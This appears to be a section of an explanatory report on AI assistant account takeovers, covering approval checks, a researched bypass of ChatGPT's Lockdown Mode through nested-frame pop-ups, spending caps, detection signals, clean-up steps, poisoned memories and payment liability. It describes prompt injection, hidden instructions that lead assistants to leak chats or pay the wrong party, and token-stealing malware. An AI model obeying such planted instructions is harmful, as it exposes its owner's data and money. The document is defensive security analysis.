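xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, has built a check with the same gap. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the check takes account of what the user requested in their own messages, while text from an email or web page doesn't count as a request. That is a good way to deal with prompt injection. An intruder's messages, however, are the user's own messages as far as the software can tell.

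When Grok Bot needs approval, it shows a card in the chat, sometimes with a warning that the action will change sign-in or security settings. Choosing "Always allow" saves a permanent rule, so a rule saved by an intruder could keep working after the intruder has gone. xAI makes approval requests expire after about ten minutes if they come from work that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine. This helps when a card sits unanswered overnight, but an intruder watching the chat has enough time to approve the request.

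Company accounts, unlike home accounts, have an administrator who can restrict what the assistant does. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for app actions to members of managed workspaces, and a saved approval can't override the workspace's restrictions. An intruder in an ordinary employee's account therefore can't loosen the company's policy. Agents that employees build may be an exception. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need a person's approval by default, but the agent's author can configure this, so an intruder in the author's account might be able to as well.

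### Lockdown Mode

In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who worry about prompt injection. It restricts the outgoing network requests that an attacker could use, through hidden instructions, to steal data.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point got around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT shows Previews in nested, restricted frames. It intercepted a Preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the frames' permissions still allowed pop-ups. The researchers added another frame inside the page, found a pop-up function there that ChatGPT had not altered, and used it to open a window without the frames' restrictions.

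An attacker could have delivered the page through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. In the desktop app, data could leave without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details became public on 5 November. Check Point told The Hacker News that the flaw was separate from the one Parameter Labs used to take over accounts, although both involved Previews.

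Lockdown Mode does little to stop an intruder who is already signed in. It is a setting, so the intruder could presumably switch it off. Most wouldn't need to, because they can read the assistant's answers in their own browser and don't have to extract data through a hidden request.

It could still prevent some takeovers. Check Point warned that attackers could use the pop-up to show a convincing fake ChatGPT update and trick the victim into installing malware. An infostealer installed that way could copy the ChatGPT session.

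### Approvals that leave the hijacked session

An intruder can approve any confirmation card shown in the hijacked session, so adding more cards or longer warnings doesn't help. Approval has to require something the intruder didn't gain by hijacking the session.

A hardware key can provide this:

1. The intruder tells the assistant to send an invoice to a client. The service holds the message.
2. The service creates a challenge tied to that exact message and recipient and sends it to the browser that made the request.
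3. The browser needs a registered key to sign the challenge, and the key needs a touch.
4. The key is on the owner's desk. No signature comes back, and the service never sends the message.

The mechanics are those of a passkey sign-in, repeated for a single action. A hardware key is safer than a synced passkey here too.

In this arrangement the request goes to the intruder's computer, and the owner sees nothing. The service can instead send a notice showing the recipient and the amount to a phone the owner registered earlier, where the owner approves or refuses the request. The notice alerts the owner that something odd is going on, but the owner could still approve the intruder's request by mistake.

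A phone is better than a security key if malware is running on the owner's computer. Most security keys have no screen, so the owner has to trust what the computer displays, and malware could show one payee while requesting a signature for another. A phone shows the payee on its own screen. Providers can get most of the benefits of both by having the phone display the details and sign with a passkey stored on it. Either way, registering a new key or phone must require a signature from one already registered, or an intruder will add their own.

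Habit is the main weakness of approvals on the owner's device. In OpenAI's Codex illustration, the reviewer found only seven of 720 requests worth refusing, so a person who approved all 720 without reading them would have agreed with the reviewer 99% of the time. People quickly learn that refusals are rarely needed. Trębacz and colleagues note the risk that users in manual mode will approve requests without understanding them, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing.

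Some users stop the approval requests altogether, including OpenAI employees, who presumably understood the tool. A "sizable minority" at the company had told Codex to run every command that begins with "python" without checking with them, which covers almost any Python program. Others switched to Full Access, where the sandbox blocks nothing.

Wu and colleagues found similar habits among the public, even though their study began with questions about privacy and put a warning beside each decision. Only 3% of participants never shared data that a task didn't need. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary. They were more careful where the stakes were obvious, choosing "always share" for 22% of financial data, compared with 56% of entertainment data.

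A provider should require the owner's approval only for a few actions that matter, such as paying someone new, sending bank details or changing a security setting. An owner who gets 30 approval requests a day will approve an unexpected one without checking, whereas it would stand out if they got only two a month.

### Caps, waiting periods and slow changes

A spending cap limits the loss without anyone having to judge each purchase. The cap has to apply to the total over a period, since an intruder facing a $50 limit on each purchase can make 20 purchases. It also has to be set somewhere the intruder can't change it. A good place is a bank that issues a separate card number with a monthly limit, because an intruder in the ChatGPT account would have to break into the bank account as well to raise the limit.

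Waiting periods work on time instead of money. The first payment to a new payee might wait 24 hours, with a notice to the owner's phone. The payment fails if the owner notices and cancels it before the wait ends. Suppose owners take 24 hours on average to notice a takeover, and the chance of noticing is the same in every hour. The chance that an intruder is still undetected after d hours is then

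e^(−d/24)

where e is about 2.718.

| Waiting period | Chance that the intruder outlasts it |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 61% |
| 24 hours | 37% |
| 48 hours | 14% |
| 72 hours | 5% |

The average is invented, and the notices should help owners detect a takeover sooner. Some takeovers will go undetected for months, and a waiting period won't help with those. Ending the intruder's session must also cancel any pending payments, or they will still go out.

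Both limits fail if the intruder can edit them, so changes that loosen the rules need a delay as well. In the simplest version, lowering a cap or removing a payee takes effect at once, while raising a cap, turning off approvals or adding a trusted device takes 48 hours and triggers a notice. Changes to the address for notices need the same delay, because an intruder would otherwise change it first.

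After a wave of phishing thefts, Singapore's banks agreed with the central bank in 2022 to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new security token on a customer's phone. A waiting period suits loosening an assistant's permissions better than it suits account recovery, where a 48-hour wait can leave the owner locked out while an intruder is at work. During a wait to loosen permissions, the owner can still tighten them immediately. The worst an intruder can do with instant tightening is set the owner's cap to zero, which is annoying but also a strong sign that something is wrong.

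### The programmer's account with limits applied

The freelance programmer's ChatGPT account had a mailbox, a calendar, private code and a payment card connected to it, and an intruder caused an expected $200 of harm an hour. The programmer now makes four changes:

- Any email with an attachment or payment details needs a touch of a registered hardware key.
- The code connector covers only the repository in use, one of four of equal value.
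- The card has a cap of $40 a day, and raising the cap takes 48 hours.
- The ten valuable accounts send their password resets to a second mailbox, which the assistant can't reach. The programmer forgets to move two of them.

All the figures are still invented.

| Route | Old h | New loss × chance per hour | New h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with changed bank details | $60 | $6,000 × 0.2% | $12 |
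| Calendar | $0 | No loss by itself | $0 |
| Misuse of private code | $40 | $1,250 × 0.8% | $10 |
| Purchases with the card | $20 | $40 × 5% | $2 |
| Accounts that email can reset | $80 | 2 × $400 × 2% | $16 |
| Total | $200 | | $40 |

The invoice fraud is still possible because the intruder can read the mail. They could write to the client from a lookalike address, or send a harmless-looking message asking the client to phone about the payment. Counting this route as closed when the connector couldn't send therefore slightly overstated the protection.

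Where the limits are set makes a large difference. The code and reset limits are set outside ChatGPT, so the intruder can't change them. If the key requirement and the cap were ordinary ChatGPT settings that anyone signed in could turn off, those two routes would go back to $60 and $20, and h would be $106.

With h at $40, the expected yearly loss is

2% × ($3,000 + $40 × 24 + $1,500) ≈ $109

compared with $186 before. The limits have also made speed less valuable. Removing the intruder after two hours instead of a day used to save $88 a year and now saves about $18.

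A takeover still costs $5,460, and $4,500 of that (82%) comes from what the intruder reads and what they leave behind. Limits on actions barely affect the reading. The programmer could connect less mail or use OpenAI's locked chats, which need an account PIN. The PIN should keep those chats from someone with a copied session, unless they can reset it from inside the account or the malware also recorded it.

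### What the limits cost

Together, the four changes save about $77 a year at these figures, which is not much in return for a daily nuisance. The key requirement alone saves about $23 (2% × $48 × 24).

Suppose the assistant sends 15 emails a working day for the programmer, a touch takes five seconds, and the programmer values an hour at $50. Requiring a touch for every email would take about 5.2 hours over 250 working days, or $260 of the programmer's time, which is more than ten times what it saves. Requiring it only for attachments and payment details, perhaps one email a day, would cost about $17, slightly less than it saves.

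Moving the password resets is a one-time job of perhaps an hour, or $50 of work, and saves $31 a year. The repository limit saves $14 a year and takes a minute or so to update whenever the programmer starts work on different code. The cap saves $9 a year and takes almost no effort until the programmer wants the assistant to buy something above it, such as a laptop. The programmer can then approve the exception with the key, if the provider allows that, or wait two days.

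Requiring a key touch takes time, and it also stops a dot from sending an invoice while its owner is asleep. Working unattended is much of the reason for having a dot. Someone who mainly wants it to watch prices and draft replies will hardly notice these limits, but someone who wants it to run a small business overnight will notice them constantly and be tempted to turn them off. That person would do better with a low payment cap and a list of approved payees, which let routine payments go through at night, than with approvals for everything.

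## Detecting a takeover and getting the intruder out

A service that treats an intruder as the customer can still notice unusual behavior on the account. How soon it removes the intruder depends heavily on what it looks for.

### Signals a provider can use

The most familiar signal is a new device or network. Okta sells software that rechecks a company's sessions whenever the IP address or device changes. Criminals respond by using a proxy in the owner's city.

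It is harder to hide one session token being used from two places. A commuter's phone changes networks too, but it doesn't keep switching between two of them every minute. A service can also set a trap by making each refresh token work only once:

1. Malware copies the refresh token from the owner's computer.
2. The thief uses it. The service gives the thief a new token and marks the old one as used.
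3. The owner's browser later presents the old token.
4. The service now knows that two parties hold copies, so it cancels the thief's new token as well. The owner signs in again, and the thief can't.

The trap does nothing while the owner's computer is switched off.

Unusually high usage revealed the intruder in the August attack on Claude accounts, but it only helps detect thieves who want computing power. It can also have innocent causes. The security company Gridinsoft advises owners who see high usage and no other sign of trouble to check their active sessions, their Claude Code authorisations and their own recent work before assuming malware.

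An intruder looking for information is more likely than the owner to connect a new service, register a passkey or read years of old chats in an afternoon. If the provider asked for a fresh passkey signature each time, a false alarm would delay the owner by only a few seconds.

Providers can also look for stolen tokens before anyone uses them. Okta notes that some organisations monitor batches of stolen data and lock the affected accounts. Anthropic could have done the same with the free batch that Okta studied. A provider can recognise its own tokens and cancel them without looking for suspicious behaviour. This should be routine, though it can't find tokens in stolen data that criminals keep to themselves.

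### What always-on agents do to these signals

A provider can combine several weak signals. For each one, it divides how often the signal appears when an intruder is present by how often it appears when there is none. If O₀ is the odds of an intruder before looking at any signals and r is the ratio for each signal, the new odds are

O = O₀ × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 has an intruder on any given day, so the starting odds are about 1 to 10,000. The other figures are also invented.

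| Signal | Ratio for a chat-only account | Ratio for an account with a dot |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar network | 60% / 3% = 20 | 60% / 3% = 20 |
| Activity while the owner is normally asleep | 60% / 3% = 20 | 100% / 100% = 1 |
| Heavy reading of old chats or mail | 50% / 1% = 50 | 50% / 10% = 5 |

If all three appear on a chat-only account, the odds of an intruder become 20 × 20 × 50 / 10,000, or 2 to 1, a 67% chance. On the account with a dot, the odds are only 1 to 100, because dots work at night and read a lot of mail. The 67% is too high, since the formula treats the signals as independent and a customer on holiday abroad could easily set off two of them at once.

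The provider can recover some of the lost evidence by judging browser sessions separately, because it knows which requests came from the dot and which came from a signed-in browser. A careful intruder would then type one instruction during the day and let the dot do the reading.

Other companies have a harder time detecting a takeover, because a dot visits them from a cloud computer no matter who gave it the job. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted AI agents were getting into American bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were racing to contain the risks. Shrivastav (2026) reports in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts* that the banks struggle to tell agents from people and to find out whether the customer agreed to the agent's access. A bank that can't tell whether an honest customer agreed to an agent's access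 is unlikely to notice a hijacked assistant.

No assistant provider appears to have published a detection rate for account takeovers. Anthropic said its systems caught the August intruder, but the number of hijacked accounts they caught wouldn't show how many they missed. A provider could measure the rate by copying sessions from volunteers' accounts, using the copies through the tools criminals use, and counting how many its systems end.

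### Why a new password may not be enough

OpenAI tells people who see activity they don't recognise to change their password, which it says ends all current sessions within 30 minutes. People who sign in through Google or Microsoft have to reset their Google or Microsoft password instead. OpenAI doesn't say whether that ends their ChatGPT sessions, so they should also sign out everywhere in ChatGPT's settings.

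Claude accounts have no password to change. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, a web session lasts 28 days, and each use restarts the 28 days. An intruder who opens a copied session every two weeks could therefore keep it indefinitely, unless the owner or Anthropic ends it.

Some tokens keep working for a time after they are cancelled. Okta describes a common type that any of a service's servers can verify without looking it up in a central database. This makes the service faster, but a server that skips the lookup will accept a cancelled token until it expires. OpenAI's 30-minute delay may come from tokens of this kind. At the programmer's original $200 of harm an hour, that delay could cost $100.

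Several other things can survive a new password:

| What can remain | Why | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens held by command-line tools | The tools keep their own sign-in files | Cancel them separately where the provider allows it |
| API keys | A key works without a sign-in | Delete it and create a new one |
| A passkey the intruder registered | It is another way to sign in | Remove it in the security settings |
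| Connector grants | Another service issued them | Cancel them at that service |
| Partner sites opened with "Sign in with ChatGPT" | Each site keeps its own session | Sign out on each site |
| Websites open in a dot's browser | The sessions are on OpenAI's computers | Clear the browser's data and sign out at the websites |
| Scheduled tasks | They run with nobody signed in | Delete them |
| Planted memories | The service stores them as the owner's | Review and delete them |
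| Malware | It can copy the new password and session | Clean or reinstall the computer |

Command-line tools are a growing target. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) reports that SpyCloud has recorded more than 130,000 infections since August by WardenStealer, malware that copies Claude Code tokens and Codex sign-in files. Another infostealer, Aoki, sorts what it finds into a folder called "AISessions". Tokens can also be stolen without an infostealer. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes an add-on that sent developers' tokens to an outside site for a month.

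An intruder might also connect a mailbox or tool server that they control, which could keep receiving the owner's data after all sessions have ended. Besides cancelling their own connectors, owners should therefore look for any they don't recognise.

### A clean-up in order

The order matters because malware or a hijacked mailbox can undo the later steps.

1. Switch to a device that the malware is unlikely to have reached, and disconnect the suspect computer from the internet. Malware on it would copy whatever the owner types next. A phone is a good choice, since Zorz reports that Anthropic saw no sign of phones or tablets being involved in August.
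2. Photograph the lists of sessions, tasks and connectors. ChatGPT doesn't show sessions that have recently ended, so this evidence disappears at the next step.
3. Sign out every session, which stops most of the hourly harm.
4. Call the bank if the intruder could have paid for anything. In the United States, a late report can cost the owner money.
5. Secure the mailbox with a new password and a second factor, sign out its other devices, and delete any forwarding rules. Whoever reads the mail can reset the other accounts.
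6. Change the assistant's password if it has one, remove unknown passkeys, and sign out every session again. The intruder may have used the mailbox to get back in after step 3.
7. Delete scheduled tasks, API keys and command-line tokens, and cancel connectors at the services that issued them. All of these can work without a session the owner can see.
8. Scan the suspect computer. Gridinsoft suggests reinstalling its system if the owner can't trust it again. If usage drains after a new sign-in, the malware is probably still there.
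9. Change the other passwords saved on that computer and end the sessions on those sites too, because the malware probably copied them all.
10. Review the memories and standing instructions, and warn anyone the intruder may have written to.
11. Restore the payment card and the connectors last, so that a mistake in an earlier step exposes as little as possible.

Anthropic's email to the August victims listed the malware scan first, while Gridinsoft advises ending the sessions first, from a clean device. Scanning first made sense for the August victims because Anthropic had already ended their sessions. An owner who discovers the takeover on their own should end the sessions first, because a three-hour scan would give the intruder three more hours, or $600 of harm at the rate above. The owner still has to scan the affected computer before signing in on it again.

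### What owners can see and cancel

The three best-known chatbots with published instructions differ a good deal. The details for Perplexity, an AI search service, come from TechCrunch's August 2026 guide, which Antipov summarises. Those for the other two come from the providers' help pages, OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Perplexity |
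|---|---|---|---|
| List of sessions | Device, approximate location, sign-in time | Device, approximate location, last update | None |
| End one session | Yes | Yes | No |
| End all sessions | Yes, within 30 minutes | Yes, immediately, but only from the web version | Yes |
| Command-line tool | Codex sessions not shown | Claude Code tokens on a separate settings page | Not covered in the guide |
| Signing back in | Password, passkey or another account | Google or an emailed link | Emailed code or link |

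Claude's "last update" time is more useful than ChatGPT's sign-in time for detecting a copied session token, because the sign-in time is still the owner's. If a laptop was off all night but its session shows activity at 3 a.m., somebody else is probably using that session. The location might also change, unless the thief uses a nearby proxy.

ChatGPT's device list leaves out connected apps and sessions on partner sites, so an owner who sees only familiar devices can't conclude that the account is safe. The list isn't available to accounts linked to a company's own sign-in. The login alerts that come with Advanced Account Security stop if the owner leaves the programme. OpenAI could offer them to everyone, because an alert can't lock anybody out.

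### How one service can warn another

If OpenAI ends a hijacked session, Google has no reason to know that a stranger controlled the programmer's mail connector. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, has published the Shared Signals Framework, which lets services pass on this information. According to IT Brief UK, companies relying on shared sign-in previously had no way to send updates after the first login, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks.

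Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define messages about sessions, and a companion standard covers problems with whole accounts. Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber (2026), in *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a draft, set out what services must support for their systems to work together. Here is how it would work if OpenAI were the sender and Google the receiver:

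1. Google asks OpenAI for a stream of events and proves its right to receive them with a short-lived OAuth token.
2. OpenAI ends the programmer's sessions and writes a message containing one event, "session-revoked". The message identifies the programmer, perhaps by email address, and gives a reason.
3. OpenAI signs the message and sends it, or Google collects it.
4. Google checks the signature with OpenAI's public key. It can then decide to cancel the mail connector's tokens or ask the programmer to approve the connection again.

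Warnings could also go the other way. If Google found that someone had stolen a Google login, it could tell Anthropic, which could end the Claude sessions that began with that login. A false message would sign honest people out, so the signature matters. But a hijacked sender could use this channel only to remove access. Sending a warning would also reveal to another company that a particular person had been hacked, which some account owners wouldn't want.

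Adoption is uneven. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page says some of the largest cloud services use the framework. Devicebase's *Available in closed beta* (2025), a repost of a Google notice, describes a trial in which Google's business accounts could receive these messages and end sessions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said it sends or receives them.

For companies, Anthropic has taken a different approach, which Okta describes as an arrangement where the company's sign-in system decides which services Claude may connect to and issues a limited token for each. Evoke Security's *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth* points out that an administrator can then revoke that access in one place, though the feature started with few connectors and required a request for early access. Home users have no administrator, so they need the provider to offer something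 similar. A button that ended every session, revoked each connector's access at the connected service and paused every task would replace much of steps 3 and 7 above.

### Restoring memory to an earlier date

Some ChatGPT plans keep a version history of saved memories, which lets the owner remove planted memories by restoring the version from the day before the takeover. But the owner may not know when the takeover happened, and the August victims probably didn't. Restoring a version old enough to be safe also deletes any accurate memories the assistant has saved since then.

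Suppose the assistant has saved 40 memories since the suspected date, and the intruder typed three of them. Restoring the memory to its state before that date removes all 40. With the device labels that Maloyan and Namiot propose, the provider could remove just the intruder's three, unless the intruder had worked through the owner's computer.

Summaries make false memories harder to remove. If ChatGPT's background process had combined one of the false memories with five true ones, deleting the original would leave the false fact in the summary. The provider would have to record which memories went into each summary, then rebuild any summary that used a false one. Where summaries are built from other summaries, it would have to trace the false memory through all of them.

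The version history must also be stored where the account can read it but not change it. Otherwise, a careful intruder would erase it as a last step. This conflicts with privacy, since an owner who deletes a memory about a divorce doesn't want a permanent copy. A fair compromise would be to keep deleted entries for 30 days, allowing earlier erasure only with a passkey signature from a device registered before the entry was made.

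Owners can't inspect a dot's memories, so the safest course after a serious takeover is probably to stop using the dot and set up a new one, but only after cleaning the memory it shares with ChatGPT.

### Who pays for the intruder's spending

Under payment law, who bears a loss depends mainly on whether the account holder authorised the payment. This is fairly clear when a stranger uses a stolen card, but much less clear when an agent pays with a card the account holder gave it.

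| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder charges the owner's credit card | Owner pays at most $50 | Owner usually pays at most €50 |
| An intruder moves money from a personal bank account | At most $50 after a prompt report, more after a late one | The same €50 limit, unless the owner was grossly negligent |
| The agent pays the wrong party without an intruder | Unclear | Unclear |
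| A client pays the intruder's false invoice | Usually the client or the owner | Usually the client or the owner |

Under Regulation E, the federal rule that covers American bank transfers, a customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and a customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of its appearing on a statement can lose everything taken after that. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Suppose a customer learns of the theft on Monday, and the intruder takes $300 that day and $900 on Friday. A report on Wednesday limits the customer's loss to $50. A report the following Monday could cost the customer $500, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented Friday's transfer.

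The rule doesn't protect against transfers by someone the customer gave the card or code to, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Courts will have to decide how this applies to an assistant. The owner can argue that nobody gave the intruder the card. A bank could reply that the owner gave it to the assistant and the assistant made the payment. The owner has the better argument, because the intruder started the transfer. The owner can't make that argument if the assistant misread a request or obeyed a hidden instruction, because no intruder was using the account.

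It is also uncertain whether a stolen ChatGPT session counts as a means of access to the bank account. If it doesn't, the $50 and $500 limits don't apply, and the owner should not be liable for any losses reported in time. Regulation E covers only personal accounts, so liability for losses from the freelance programmer's business account would depend on the contract with the bank and on whether the bank's security procedures were commercially reasonable.

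In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, but not if the theft was impossible to notice before the payment, which is often true of a copied session. The bank bears the loss if it didn't require strong authentication, a check based on at least two separate kinds of proof. A grossly negligent customer bears the whole loss. The directive's example of gross negligence is keeping a security code next to the card in a form that others can easily read, and a bank might argue that saving a PIN in an assistant's memory is equally negligent.

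Most of these protections do not cover the false invoice because the client approved the payment. The client may still owe the programmer the money. In a 2018 case over the sale of 20 cars, a hacker had sent false bank details from the seller's email account, and an American appeals court held that the loss should depend on which side had failed to take ordinary care. A programmer who had ignored warnings about the assistant account could lose under that test. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name against the account number before a transfer, which should expose some of these invoices.

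Each of these disputes depends on who told the agent to act, but the records may show only that the instruction came from the owner's account. Standards bodies have begun to work on this. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session on tracing what agents do for people at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Until providers keep records of who gave each instruction, the photographs from step 2 may be the owner's best evidence.
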